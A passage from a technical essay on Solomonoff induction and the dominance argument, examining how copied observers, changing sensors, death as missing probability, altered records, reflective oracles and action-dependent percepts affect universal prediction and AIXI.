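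*The Observer Strikes Back* (2015) assumes that we are equally likely to be any copy of our present data. This usually gives the same predictions about what comes next in a known world as fixing ξ in advance. If all observers start with equal weights and we discard those whose data differ from ours, the rest still have equal weights. The predictions can differ when someone copies observers.

### Addresses in a branching world

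Suppose a machine duplicates the camera and all its copies every second, and in each resulting pair one camera writes 0 to its file while the other writes 1. After n seconds there are 2<sup>n</sup> cameras, and each string of n bits appears in exactly one file. This world involves no chance, and a short program describes it.

A physicalist who knows their address can predict every bit. But the address consists of one choice per branching, so after n seconds a typical one takes about n bits to describe. Most infinite addresses cannot be printed by any program, so the bridge rule is uncomputable for nearly every camera. M loses about one bit more per second than this physicalist, as it does on the digits of Ω. M predicts about as well as the physicalist only if the address follows a computable pattern, such as "always the copy that writes 0".

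By contrast, the rule "take either branch with probability 1/2" stays the same length no matter how many branchings there are. It makes P the fair-coin distribution, and M's regret against P stays below a fixed constant in all 2<sup>n</sup> files.

Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics describes a world that branches at every measurement. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) suggests that almost all our beliefs, apart from those about fundamental physics, are about where we are in that world. The essay takes the objective probabilities from the Born rule. If that rule gives one of two outcomes a probability of 0.9, a physicalist who counts branches gives it 0.5. Both rules are computable, so M dominates both distributions. If the Born rule is right, the branch counter loses an average of about 0.53 bits more per measurement than someone who uses the rule.

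*Does Probability Require a Single History?* (2026) discusses Barrett's objection to probabilities in a branching world. If both later observers are my future selves, each result should have probability 1, and if neither is, probability 0. Giving every result probability 1 can't reduce to a sequence prior. After n branchings, all 2<sup>n</sup> strings would have probability 1, while M's probabilities for them add up to at most 1, so M would fall short by at least n bits on some string. The paper answers that the Born rule gives probabilities to what an observer's record shows, not to whether that observer exists.

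The Born rule may not provide a complete locator distribution. *The Future-Record Model of Everettian Probability* (2026) considers automated experiments whose results nobody reads. The Born rule still applies to the records, but picking out an observer among the outcomes requires another rule.

### Ninety-nine copies of one camera

In the earlier example, cameras A and B have written 0 and 1. A physicalist who gives every camera equal weight assigns each file probability 1/2. Suppose someone then copies A until there are 99 cameras with A's file, and every camera writes another 0. The same rule now assigns probability 99/100 to the string 00 and 1/100 to the string 10.

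No distribution over sequences can agree with both counts. Every file that begins with 00 also begins with 0, so P(00) can't exceed P(0), which was 1/2. The same inequality holds for semimeasures, so neither M nor any semimeasure in its mixture matches the head counter.

We could try to avoid the conflict by using only the final count. But suppose that someone copies B too, a second later.

| Second | Cameras with A's file | Cameras with B's file | Share with A's file |
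|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 99 | 1 | 99/100 |
| 3 | 99 | 9,801 | 1/100 |

If the copying never stops, there may be no final count, and the shares need not settle down.

So the head counter has a separate distribution for each second, and no single distribution over sequences agrees with all of them. If the head counts are computable, M can still come fairly close to any one of these distributions, because its mixture includes the distribution that draws the first t symbols according to the count at second t and then writes 0s. Describing this takes K(t) bits plus a constant, so the probability M assigns falls short of the head count's by at most that many bits, or roughly 30 for a typical t near a million.

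But no single limit covers every t. Suppose one camera always writes 0. Each second, a new copy splits off and writes a 1, and someone copies it until it makes up 99% of all cameras. The strings 1, 01, 001 and so on are then each held by 99% of cameras in their own second. None of these strings is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under M add up to at most 1. At least one of the first million therefore has a probability of no more than a millionth, which is more than 19 bits short of its 99% share. With more strings, the shortfall can be as large as we like.

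### What the head counter can still predict

The conflict is smaller if the physicalist only forecasts the next symbol, since M's regret against any computable forecaster stays below a fixed limit. In the first example, all the successors of a camera that has written 0 write another 0, so the physicalist gives another 0 a probability of 1. Multiplying the forecasts gives the sequence 00 a probability of 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which no longer exceeds the probability of the sequence 0.

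The problem arises with predictions further ahead. Suppose each camera seals its first reading in an envelope and writes blanks until after the copying. Before the copying, counting cameras gives probability 1/2 that the envelope contains a 0. Afterwards it gives 99/100, although the only new observation is another blank, which was certain. A sequence prior cannot change its prediction in this way, because an observation with probability 1 rules nothing out.

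A bookmaker could exploit the change. Before the copying, the head counter would accept 51 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the reading is 0. After it, the head counter would buy the ticket back for 98 cents. Each of the hundred successors therefore loses 47 cents, whatever the envelope contains.

The dominance argument therefore covers head counting only as a way of forecasting the next symbol. A physicalist who takes head counting as an account of how probable each history is has a view that no sequence prior reproduces.

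### Splitting the weight

The physicalist can restore consistency by dividing A's weight among the copies. Each of the 99 copies then has probability 1/198, the string 00 keeps probability 1/2, and camera B keeps the other half. If a program can trace which camera came from which, P is computable and M dominates it.

The drawback is that observers no longer count equally. Before opening the envelopes, the hundred cameras have identical files, but B has 99 times the weight of each of the others. This physicalist considers it fair for each camera to bet a dollar at even odds that its reading is 1, but if all of them do, 99 lose.

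The physicalist also has to say what counts as a line of descent. This is easy if a copy splits off from an original that stays in place. It is harder if a machine scans the camera, destroys it and builds 99 new ones, or later merges several copies into one.

*Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, an online post, argues against this repair. A coin flip decides whether to copy you once. Splitting the weight gives probability 1/2 to being uncopied and 1/4 to being each of the two copies. One particular copy is then shot. The post argues that the survivor no longer needs an extra bit to specify which copy they are, so "uncopied" and "surviving copy" should each have probability 1/2. It then describes three deals in chocolate bars that look good at the time but together leave both copies worse off and the uncopied person no better off.

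A commenter replies that the hypotheses describe whole histories of experience, so not being shot is an ordinary observation. It rules out one hypothesis, which had probability 1/4, and leaves the other two in the ratio 2 to 1, so you are uncopied with probability 2/3 and the survivor with probability 1/3. The trap then fails because you would refuse the last deal. You would lose 2 bars if you are uncopied and gain 2.1 if you are the survivor, an expected loss of about 0.63 bars. The commenter is right about sequence priors, which never transfer an excluded history's weight to one particular rival.

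### A prior over moments

Another repair is to assign probabilities to single moments of experience instead of histories. This is the idea behind UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and later rejected it.

A moment includes its memories, and we can code it as a finite string x. UDASSA gives it the weight

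m(x) = Σ<sub>p</sub> 2<sup>−length(p)</sup>,

where p runs over the self-delimiting programs that print exactly x and halt. A later moment can have more weight than an earlier moment that it remembers, so the rule that blocked the head counter doesn't apply.

To get answers about copies, supporters usually make two further assumptions, nicknamed "world and claw". The first is that the shortest programs for our experiences simulate a physical world and then extract one observer's experience from it, as the claw in an arcade machine picks up one toy. The second is that the program's text divides in the same way, with some bits for the world and separate bits for the claw. We can then hold the world fixed and compare observers by the number of bits in their claws.

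Both assumptions are plausible but unproven. Even if the shortest program simulates a world, it might save space by using the same bits twice, for example by reading the code for the physics again as a set of coordinates.

Under these assumptions, the result for the 99 copies depends on how the claw works. If it uses coordinates, pointing at each copy takes about as many bits as pointing at the original did, so together the copies have about 99 times the original's weight. If it searches for cameras with A's file and then picks, say, the 57th, each copy needs about log<sub>2</sub> 99, or 6.6, extra bits, so together the copies have only the original's weight. Commenters on the chocolate-bar post work through both cases for two copies and reach opposite conclusions about whether to accept the first deal.

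UDASSA therefore doesn't guarantee identical copies equal weight either. A copy next to a conspicuous landmark might have a shorter claw, and so more weight, than an identical copy elsewhere. Since nobody knows what the shortest claws are, we can mostly only guess at the weights.

Weighting single moments also gives up any built-in connection between one moment and the next, which damages ordinary prediction. Suppose you remember n 1s and compare the weights of two possible next moments, one with another 1 and one with a 0. A program for either has to specify n, plus a constant number of bits. The world of endless 1s has simple laws, but n is needed in the claw to fix where it stops reading. If the world instead switches to 0 after n 1s, its laws have to include n, and the claw can stop at the first 0. The two weights therefore stay within a fixed factor of each other, so the probability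 of another 1 never approaches certainty, however large n becomes, whereas under M it does. A supporter of UDASSA could restore the connection by weighting whole histories instead of moments, but that would be a sequence prior again.

### Conditioning on the existence of an observer

If a world contains no observers, it contains no file to predict. Physicalists therefore often condition on there being an observer. If E is that condition, the resulting distribution is

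P<sub>E</sub>(x) = P(x and E) / P(E).

Suppose a program can decide whether E holds, for example by checking whether there is a camera on the harbour wall at noon on the first day. It can then calculate the numerator and denominator of the fraction, so P<sub>E</sub> is computable and M dominates it. The upper bound on M's regret rises only by the number of bits needed to describe the test, even if just one world in a billion contains a camera.

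Now suppose the harbourmaster puts up a camera only when a certain computer prints a 1, and coin tosses determine the computer's program. Another program can confirm that a camera will go up, but it can't always confirm that none will. It can therefore approximate P(x and E) from below, but not necessarily the fraction P(x and E)/P(E), because its estimate of P(E) also rises, which lowers the fraction.

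M still dominates P(x and E), which equals P(E) times P<sub>E</sub>(x). So M dominates P<sub>E</sub> too, and the limit on regret rises by the length of the test's description plus log<sub>2</sub>(1/P(E)) bits. The second term is about 10 bits if one world in a thousand contains an observer, and 100 bits if one in 2<sup>100</sup> does.

We can often reduce the number of extra bits by including a rough figure for how rare observers are. Let k be the largest whole number for which 2<sup>k</sup> P(E) is at most 1. Multiplying P(x and E) by 2<sup>k</sup> gives another lower semicomputable semimeasure, which is always more than half of P<sub>E</sub>(x). The number of extra bits is then at most K(k) + 1, plus a constant. A standard self-delimiting code for 100 takes 11 bits, so in the second example the number of extra bits falls from 100 to about 12, plus that constant.

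In each case the condition must not change as the file grows. *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation* (2010) conditions on the universe containing at least one instance of our data. If we repeated this conditioning every second with the latest data, we would in effect be restricting ξ to the observers who see red, and the probabilities of different files could again add up to more than 1.

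### Müller on copied observers

In *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller (2024) argues that no description of a world from the outside settles what a copied observer should expect. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan them and run the result as a computer simulation. The patient asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. Running the procedure on many people and questioning them afterwards wouldn't answer this, because every simulated person would say yes.

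*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024) makes the same point with an observer called Freya. A machine duplicates her, and one copy wakes in a blue room and the other in a green one. Outsiders can check everything that classical physics predicts about this experiment, and all of it is compatible with any probability that Freya will see green. She could go through the machine many times and keep statistics, but her copies would end up with different statistics. Jones and Müller use the term *Restriction A* when a theory doesn't give a joint probability distribution for what all the agents in an experiment observe. Here classical physics doesn't give a distribution even for what Freya alone will observe.

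Adding a locator distribution gives her a forecast, but that forecast can conflict with other people's. In another of their experiments, Freya and Wigner are asleep while someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a machine turns Freya into, say, 99 copies and doesn't copy Wigner. Suppose Freya follows the philosopher Adam Elga's principle and gives equal probability to all copies she can't tell apart. Jones and Müller also assume that learning which of several identical copies she is wouldn't change her predictions. She then gives heads a probability of 99/100, while Wigner gives it 1/2, although they have the same information about the coin.

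Each of these forecasts fits a sequence prior for that person's file, and M dominates both priors. But no joint distribution for the two files has both forecasts as its marginals, because Freya wakes to heads exactly when Wigner does. This disagreement doesn't affect the dominance argument, which applies to each file separately.

A physicalist can answer Müller by denying that Freya's question has a definite answer. *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), an updated version of the 2024 paper, compares this reply to saying that "Are viruses alive?" has only a vague answer. Müller finds the reply unsatisfactory, because anyone who goes through the machine will experience something and may badly want guidance beforehand. A physicalist who gives this reply has no P for Freya, so M has no forecast to match.

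Srednicki and Hartle give a more useful physicalist answer. They agree that the physical theory doesn't determine which copy is us, and they state the missing assumption explicitly as ξ. As long as ξ is computable and fixed in advance, the prior over physical worlds reduces to a prior over observation sequences. Their tests work best when the choice of ξ affects which theory of the universe our data support, as in the red and blue cycles. It is less clear how these tests would settle a dispute about Freya, since for any result in her experiment there is a copy who sees it.

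Müller's own solution does not use a locator. He starts from the observer's present state, coded as a string, and uses a rescaled version of M as the objective chance of each next state. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, explain how this produces an apparent world. Any computable world with a computable pointer to one string inside it yields a distribution μ, and the observer's experiences will come to follow μ with a chance of at least about 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>. This is the dominance argument in reverse. M's forecasts converge to μ's with μ-probability 1, and dominance guarantees that any event with μ-probability 1 has a probability of at least about 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> under M.

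If repeated duplication turns one person into 2<sup>n</sup> copies, the chance of becoming each one depends on how compressible that future is, given the person's present state, and not directly on the number of copies. McQueen, who defends realism, objects that it is unclear what these chances belong to. If a persisting self jumps from state to state, it seems to reach only one of the copies, leaving the others without a self. If a self is just a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them, and McQueen thinks this requires the physical world that Müller has removed. Müller replies that all the copies are equally conscious and that the theory takes "What will happen to me next?" as a basic question, much as practical quantum theory uses measurement without defining it.

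This reply makes the theory usable, but the present version also represents experience as a single string that only grows. It assumes that an observer never forgets anything, so each state has exactly one possible predecessor. In the coloured-rooms experiment, the machine finally erases both copies' memories of the rooms and merges them into one Freya. She then has two pasts and remembers neither room, which such a string can't represent. Müller is working on a version that allows forgetting.

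## The assumption that the bridge stays fixed

The dominance argument uses one bridge rule S for the whole file. Real sensors wear out, and people repair, replace and upgrade them. Most such changes cause no trouble, because S can include different instructions for later parts of the file.

### Sensors that change

Suppose the harbourmaster plans to swap the ordinary camera for an inverted one on day 1,000. The physicalist can combine the two bridge rules into a single rule that uses the first until day 1,000 and the second from then on. The combined rule is computable, and describing it takes at most as many bits as describing the two rules and the date, plus a constant. M's mixture includes the resulting distribution, so the upper limit on M's regret rises by at most that many bits.

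Some changes add nothing to the bridge. If S copies the voltage on the camera's output wire, and salt slowly corrodes the sensor, the corrosion happens in the world, so Q already covers it. The file can also accommodate an upgrade, since a new camera that distinguishes four colours can write two bits per reading instead of one. If someone switches the camera off overnight, the file continues in the morning. But the physicalist has to say which device continues the file after a replacement, much as they had to choose among copies of a camera.

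A physicalist who doesn't know whether the bridge will change can use a mixture. Suppose the beacon always shines, each reading is correct with probability 0.9, and each second a relay has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and permanently inverting the output. After a long run of 1s, a single 0 raises the probability of a failed relay to about 1%. A second 0 in a row raises it to 9%, a third to 48% and a fourth to 89%. These updates are ordinary conditioning under a computable P, which M dominates.

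By contrast, a physicalist who is certain that the relay can't fail never adapts. After a failure they lose about 2.5 bits more per second, on average, than someone who knows the output is inverted. M's regret against the more flexible physicalist stays below a fixed limit.

The bridge therefore needs to be fixed only in the sense that one program turns each world into one growing sequence of observations. Problems arise if the sequence ends or if someone changes the observations already in it.

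### The anvil

Bensinger imagines giving AIXI a body and rewarding it for scientific discoveries. In one experiment, it drops an anvil on its own hardware. AIXI has many hypotheses about what it would observe afterwards, but none in which it would observe nothing, because a standard Solomonoff predictor assumes its data continue forever.

Bensinger argues that even if AIXI's hypotheses included programs that halt, it would not learn that its observations will end when the anvil fills its view. A halt instruction takes extra bits, and no past observation can favour it, because the data have never ended before, so the shortest program that fits the data so far will not halt. He says the same of programs that switch to a blank signal after the crash, because a simpler program will fit the same past and then print garbage.

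Bensinger grants that the data sometimes point to a blank signal. After the readings 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, a simple program might count down to 0 and stay there. But he sees no reason to expect a lifetime of complicated observations to look like a countdown just before a fatal accident.

He is right that an observer can't learn about its own first death from experience, but his reply doesn't show that M leaves out death. M includes programs that stop producing output. If a program needs c extra bits to stop, it still has 2<sup>−c</sup> times the weight of the matching program that continues.

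Stopping might also require no extra code. Suppose a program simulates the harbour and copies each reading that a working camera produces. Once an anvil has crushed the camera, there are no more readings to copy, so the output ends without a separate halt instruction. A program that copies the voltage at a certain place would instead go on to output noise from the wreckage. Which of these bridges is shorter depends on the programming language and on how hard it is to describe a working camera. We can't use the file to choose between the two programs, because they make the same predictions until the anvil lands.

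### Missing probability as a chance of death

If a semimeasure gives the possible next symbols a total probability of less than 1, we can read the missing part as the probability that there is no next symbol. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent's death this way. It also shows that we can replace the missing probability with an explicit "death" observation that repeats forever. For an agent that maximizes reward, every plan has the same value in both versions if the death observation carries a reward of 0.

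This reading gives M a way to represent death, but its estimate of the risk can still be badly wrong. Suppose a camera writes one bit a day, always a 1, and each day there is a 1% chance that a storm destroys it. The correct hypothesis gives a run of n 1s the probability 0.99<sup>n</sup>. A rival hypothesis, on which storms are harmless, gives every such run probability 1. Each day that the camera survives, the correct hypothesis loses 1% of its weight relative to the rival. After 1,000 days, its relative weight has fallen by a factor of about 23,000, although the danger is the same as on the first day.

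Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Normalizing a hypothesis means rescaling its probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1, which removes the risk of death. If the true hypothesis is computable, M's mixture also includes its normalized version, and M's forecasts approach those of the normalized version instead of those of the true one. Only the observer's death could favour the true hypothesis over the normalized one, and the observer can't learn from that.

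So the last step of the dominance argument fails here. M dominates the physicalist's P, but its forecasts don't converge to P's. The regret bound still holds, but it doesn't guarantee convergence, because log loss scores only the symbols that appear. The physicalist who correctly allows for storms loses about 0.0145 bits on every day that the camera survives, while the forecaster who thinks storms are harmless loses nothing.

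The distortion is largest for cameras that survive unusually long, and only about one in 23,000 survives for 1,000 days. About 37% survive for 100 days, and if the two hypotheses start with equal weights, the correct one still has a weight of about 27% at that point.

Survival is not evidence, however, against risks that the observer hasn't yet faced. Suppose that under one hypothesis, any wave above ten metres destroys the camera. During years of calm weather, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as a rival in which the camera survives such waves, so it loses no weight. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that it will live forever, "but not necessarily that it is immortal". Their example is an agent that never jumps off a cliff and so never loses its belief that jumping is fatal.

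### Doubts about the death reading

Sterkenburg doubts that missing probability should represent something like the end of the universe. Sequence prediction is supposed to be universal because we can code any prediction problem as a string of bits, so he asks why we shouldn't code the possible end in the string too. He also finds it unclear what it would mean for a predictor to converge on a semimeasure.

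We can follow his suggestion by having the bridge rule write an end mark at every step after a storm destroys the camera. P is then an ordinary computable measure, and the convergence theorems apply. The regret bound now also covers the camera's destruction, so M assigns any history that ends in a storm at least 2<sup>−K(P)</sup> times the probability that the physicalist assigns it.

But the theorems allow M to misjudge the danger. Suppose M put the daily risk at almost 0 instead of 1%. The squared error would be about 0.0002 a day, and the camera survives for about 100 days on average, so the expected total would be about 0.02. If P takes 10 bits to describe, Solomonoff's bound allows a total of 6.9. M eventually converges to P, but perhaps only by learning that one end mark follows another.

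An end mark is most useful to someone who outlives the camera. A harbourmaster who reads the files of many cameras can learn from their end marks how dangerous storms are, but a forecaster that runs on the camera's own hardware never reads its own end mark.

Another interpretation treats the missing probability as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider it as natural as the death reading. The program in the earlier example prints a 1, then prints a 0 with probability 3/8, another 1 with probability 3/8, and nothing more with probability 1/4. On the death reading, the file ends after the first 1 with probability 1/4. On the ignorance reading, there is a next symbol, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how to divide the last 1/4 between 0 and 1, so the probability of another 1 could be anything from 3/8 to 5/8.

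The choice of reading affects decisions. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the next symbol is a 1 and nothing otherwise. On the death reading, someone who sells the ticket expects to pay out 37.5 cents. On the ignorance reading, a seller who plans for the worst case, as the paper's main decision rule requires, expects to pay out 62.5 cents. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

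The death reading is always mathematically possible. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1, there is exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences in which each string's missing probability is the chance that the sequence ends there. Their paper *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also introduces the missing probability as a way to allow for an interaction that may end.

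Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death, and there is a reason to doubt that it does. A program can stop producing output because it is searching for a number that doesn't exist, which has nothing to do with physical damage. M includes such programs only because no algorithm can identify and remove them all. M's missing probability is therefore a poor estimate of anyone's risk of dying, though it is reasonable to interpret missing probability as death in a particular physicalist's P if that physicalist's cameras can break.

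### Altered records

So far the file has accurately recorded what the camera saw. Now suppose the beacon is always dark, so the camera writes a 0 every second, but a clerk changes each 0 to a 1 before the next forecast. After three seconds the camera has written 000, but the file contains 111.

A physicalist who knows about the clerk predicts another 0 and never loses anything. A forecaster who applies M to the file sees an unbroken run of 1s and predicts another 1. When a 0 arrives, the forecast fails, but the clerk then removes the evidence.

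M's losses in this case have no upper limit. The strings 0, 10, 110 and so on represent the altered file followed by the new 0. None is a prefix of another, so their probabilities under M add up to at most 1. M's probability for a run of 1s stays above some fixed positive number, however long the run. The probabilities M gives to a 0 after each run therefore have a finite sum, so their average over the first million seconds is at most a constant divided by a million. The average loss over that period is then at least about 20 bits per second, less a constant, and it grows as the file gets longer.

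M still dominates every computable P, so the fourth step of the dominance argument is sound. What fails is the link between dominance and the total loss, on which the last step relies. With a true record, the forecasts for the first three symbols multiply to give the probability of a single string:

M(0) × M(0 | 0) × M(0 | 00) = M(000).

With the clerk at work, the product is

M(0) × M(0 | 1) × M(0 | 11),

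which isn't M's probability for any string. Dominance limits the loss on one growing string, but here each forecast starts from a string that doesn't extend the previous one as the camera saw it.

The physicalist avoids this problem by treating "the file now reads 111" as a fact about the world that could have come about in several ways, while the forecaster who uses M takes it to mean that the camera saw 111. Bensinger makes this criticism of AIXI, since none of AIXI's hypotheses makes its future behaviour depend on a physical object that stores its memories. He adds that pointing a sensor at the storage cells wouldn't help.

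In the harbour, for example, suppose a second camera films the clerk and nobody alters its readings. The combined file then shows the clerk arriving every second, always alongside a 1 from the first camera, so M has no basis for predicting a 0. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who can only watch the screen and press buttons. The screen can show misleading images, but the game can't edit the player's memory.

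We could instead tell the forecaster about the clerk and have it apply M to the unknown true history. This helps, but the file reads 111… no matter what the camera saw, so it carries no information about that history. A short program prints 1s forever, so M's probability that the true next symbol is a 1 stays above a fixed positive number. The forecaster therefore still loses at least a fixed amount every second. The physicalist does better only because they already knew that the beacon was dark.

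A single alteration adds only a limited amount to M's regret. Suppose the clerk acts once, leaving the record r, and the file then grows normally according to a computable distribution T. M's mixture includes the distribution that starts with r and continues according to T. M's regret from then on is therefore at most K(r) + K(T) bits, plus a constant. Total regret stays finite after any finite number of alterations, but it can grow without limit if the clerk never stops.

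A defender of the dominance argument can reply that an observation sequence is, by definition, what the observer actually perceived, so the clerk's file doesn't qualify. The theorem then holds, but only for forecasters with reliable memories. A physical prior can also produce forecasts for those with unreliable memories, and these forecasts need not come from any single sequence prior.

### A towel on the camera

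Even if the sensor works and the record is accurate, M can make strange predictions about a first encounter. Kosoy and Appel's example is a towel thrown over a camera. This event is very simple to describe in pixels, since they all go black, but complicated to describe in physics, because the description has to pick out the towel, the camera and their positions among all the particles in the harbour.

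Suppose the camera records whole pictures and has never recorded a completely black one. Under the ordinary hypothesis, if a towel covers the lens, the pictures will be black until someone removes it, and then the harbour will reappear. A second hypothesis makes the same predictions until the first black picture, after which anything may follow. We can make "anything" precise by using M, started afresh, to predict everything after that picture.

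Let c be the number of extra bits needed to state this exception. The second hypothesis then starts with about 2<sup>−c</sup> times the weight of the first. Both give the same probability P(x) to every record x without a black picture, so the ratio of their weights is still

2<sup>−c</sup> P(x) / P(x) = 2<sup>−c</sup>.

If c is 20, the exception has about a millionth of the ordinary hypothesis's weight after one day, and also after a thousand years.

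An exception tied to a date, such as "anything may follow after picture n", takes about K(n) bits to state, which is about 30 for a typical n near a million and about 50 for one near a trillion. As the record grows, most of the dated exceptions that could still come true have longer and longer descriptions, but an exception tied to a simple event that hasn't happened yet keeps the same description, so it doesn't become less likely with time.

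This is consistent with dominance, which limits M's total loss without requiring M to rule out every exception before it is tested. Until the first black picture, the two hypotheses make the same forecasts, so the exception adds nothing to M's loss. If someone then throws a towel over the camera and the harbour reappears as usual when it is removed, the exception adds at most log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 2<sup>−c</sup>) bits. This bound is about 0.17 bits if c is 3 and about a millionth of a bit if c is 20. After that, the exception has almost no weight left, and a second towel causes no such uncertainty.

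The loss in bits is small, but a decision may depend on the first forecast. If c is 10, M gives odds of about a thousand to one against the exception, which might be too risky if a ship depends on the camera. The value of c also depends on the programming language. Some universal priors make c equal to 1, which gives the exception a third of the two hypotheses' combined weight, and a record without a black picture can't correct this.

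Kosoy and Appel conclude that this kind of reasoning gives the observer a special status, since putting a towel over a camera shouldn't make the laws of physics fail. A physicalist who allows only exceptions stated in physical terms might need 500 bits to describe the towel and the camera, and would give the exception a relative weight of about 2<sup>−500</sup>.

But starting with physical worlds doesn't guarantee this result. If the physicalist allows every computable bridge, one of them copies the camera's pictures until the first black one, after which anything can follow. The laws of physics stay intact, and specifying the exception again takes only about c bits. To avoid this, the physicalist has to forbid such bridges or give them much less weight. The same choice can be built into a sequence prior. If the physicalist's restricted prior is computable, M's mixture includes the distribution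 it induces, although M still gives some weight to the exceptions that the physicalist has excluded.

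## The assumption that the observer only watches

So far the camera has hung on a wall, and neither forecasts nor actions have changed what it records. A reasoner that is part of the world can change its own observations, because other things may respond to its forecasts and because it may move around and act.

### A beacon that contradicts M

Suppose a device in the harbour calculates M's forecasts. Each second it makes the beacon produce the bit to which M assigns the lower probability, or a 1 if there is a tie. M then never assigns the observed bit a probability above 1/2, so its loss is at least 1 bit every second. A physicalist who knows the rule and can use the device has no loss, so after a million seconds M's regret is at least a million bits.

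This doesn't contradict the theorem. No program can calculate M's forecasts, so the physicalist's P is uncomputable. Putnam used the same construction against computable forecasters, and this argument applies it to M.

As with the digits of Ω, the fair coin in the mixture keeps M's total loss after t seconds within a constant of t bits. M's forecasts therefore approach 1/2, as they would for a fair coin, even though the beacon follows an exact rule.

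Feedback from forecasts to observations can also be harmless. Suppose a universal prior gives 99% of its weight to a file of endless 1s and 1% to M, and the beacon shows whichever bit has the higher probability under this prior. The beacon then shows 1s forever, and the prior's total loss stays below 0.015 bits. Feedback stops the theorem from applying only if it makes the file uncomputable.

A real harbour could contain only a computable approximation to M, and M itself would learn to predict a beacon that contradicted the approximation's forecasts. The dominance argument therefore still applies to an ideal forecaster outside the world, but not to one that is a machine in the harbour.

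We could try to extend the theorem to that machine by letting the hypotheses use an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why an ordinary oracle doesn't help. A deterministic oracle that makes M's forecasts computable also allows new hypotheses, and the best mixture of this larger class can't be computed even with that oracle.

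### Oracles that can answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gets around this by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. A program can ask a *reflective oracle* whether another program, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.7. The other program may use the same oracle. The oracle answers "yes" if the probability is above the threshold and "no" if it is below. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may toss a coin, fair or biased.

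The coin tosses prevent contradictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of a "liar" program, which queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong, because always answering "yes" would make that probability 0 and always answering "no" would make it 1. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the probability is exactly 1/2, the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

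Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that a single oracle can do this consistently for all programs. For programs that never halt, the oracle behaves as if the missing probability were divided in some way between the outputs 0 and 1, so every program with access to the oracle defines a proper probability distribution over sequences. A program with the oracle can also run a predictor, here called R, that dominates all these distributions. Unlike M's forecasts, R belongs to its own hypothesis class.

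We can rebuild the contrary beacon with R in place of M. Each second, a computer in the harbour queries the oracle on whether R's probability for a 1 is above 1/2. The beacon shows 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". This harbour is in R's class, so if it takes 20 bits to describe, R's expected regret against a physicalist who knows the rule is at most 20 bits. Whenever R's forecast differs from 1/2, R loses more than 1 bit and the physicalist loses nothing, so this happens fewer than 20 times on average. In all other seconds, R's forecast is exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers at random, with odds that approach those of a fair coin, so knowing the rule no longer helps the physicalist.

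### What the oracle costs

The dominance argument still works with a reflective oracle if we change "computable" to "computable with the oracle". No program can replace the oracle. At best, a program can approximate a suitably chosen reflective oracle with guesses that eventually settle, but we won't know when they have. Wyeth and Hutter count this as a strength, since nobody has shown that AIXI can be approximated this well.

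R's class also leaves out some worlds. The beacon that contradicted M always showed a 1 in a tie. A program can't use a reflective oracle to build such a beacon for R, because the oracle doesn't reliably indicate when a probability is exactly 1/2. If the beacon existed anyway, R would lose at least 1 bit every second. So R doesn't dominate the P of a physicalist who believes in such a beacon.

Reasoners that predict one another must also share an oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls this a kind of "precomputed consistency", because the oracle's answers are already consistent with one another before the reasoners meet. Two robots built by different firms would not share an oracle.

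The same paper objects that the oracle can divide a stalled program's missing probability in any way, regardless of simplicity. This doesn't harm predictions in worlds that keep producing output. The paper also constructs a different oracle, which answers questions only about the mixture's forecasts and leaves out the missing probability. This oracle requires all the reasoners to share one prior and each program to set a limit, before each output, on how many questions it will ask. An agent with this oracle can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and only approximately.

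### Percepts that depend on actions

Suppose the camera is now on a robot that turns left or right each second and then records one bit, its *percept*. The beacon is on the left and always lit, there is nothing on the right, and each reading is correct with probability 0.9. The probability of recording 11 is 0.81 if the robot turns left twice but 0.09 if it turns right and then left, so no single distribution over percepts can express both.

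We therefore need a distribution over percepts for each sequence of actions. Let ν(e‖a) be the probability that the world produces the percepts e if the robot takes the actions a. Each percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. A physicalist can get ν by treating the signal to the robot's motor as an input and letting the laws of physics determine the rest.

AIXI uses a universal mixture of such distributions:

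A(e‖a) = Σ<sub>ν</sub> 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup> ν(e‖a).

A's regret on the percepts is at most K(ν) bits, by the same argument as for M, whatever actions the robot takes and however it chooses them. The dominance argument therefore extends to observers that act, but it still leaves the robot's decisions outside the world, since no hypothesis in the mixture explains why the robot turned left.

We can include those decisions by alternating actions and percepts in one string and applying M to all of it. The forecast for a percept is then M's conditional probability given the history and the latest action. Wyeth and Hutter call an agent that plans with these forecasts *joint AIXI*. If the robot ran an ordinary program in a computable world, the string would have a computable distribution and M would dominate it. But joint AIXI uses M to choose its actions, so its history may be uncomputable, like the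 file from the contrary beacon. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

### A lamp that copies a switch

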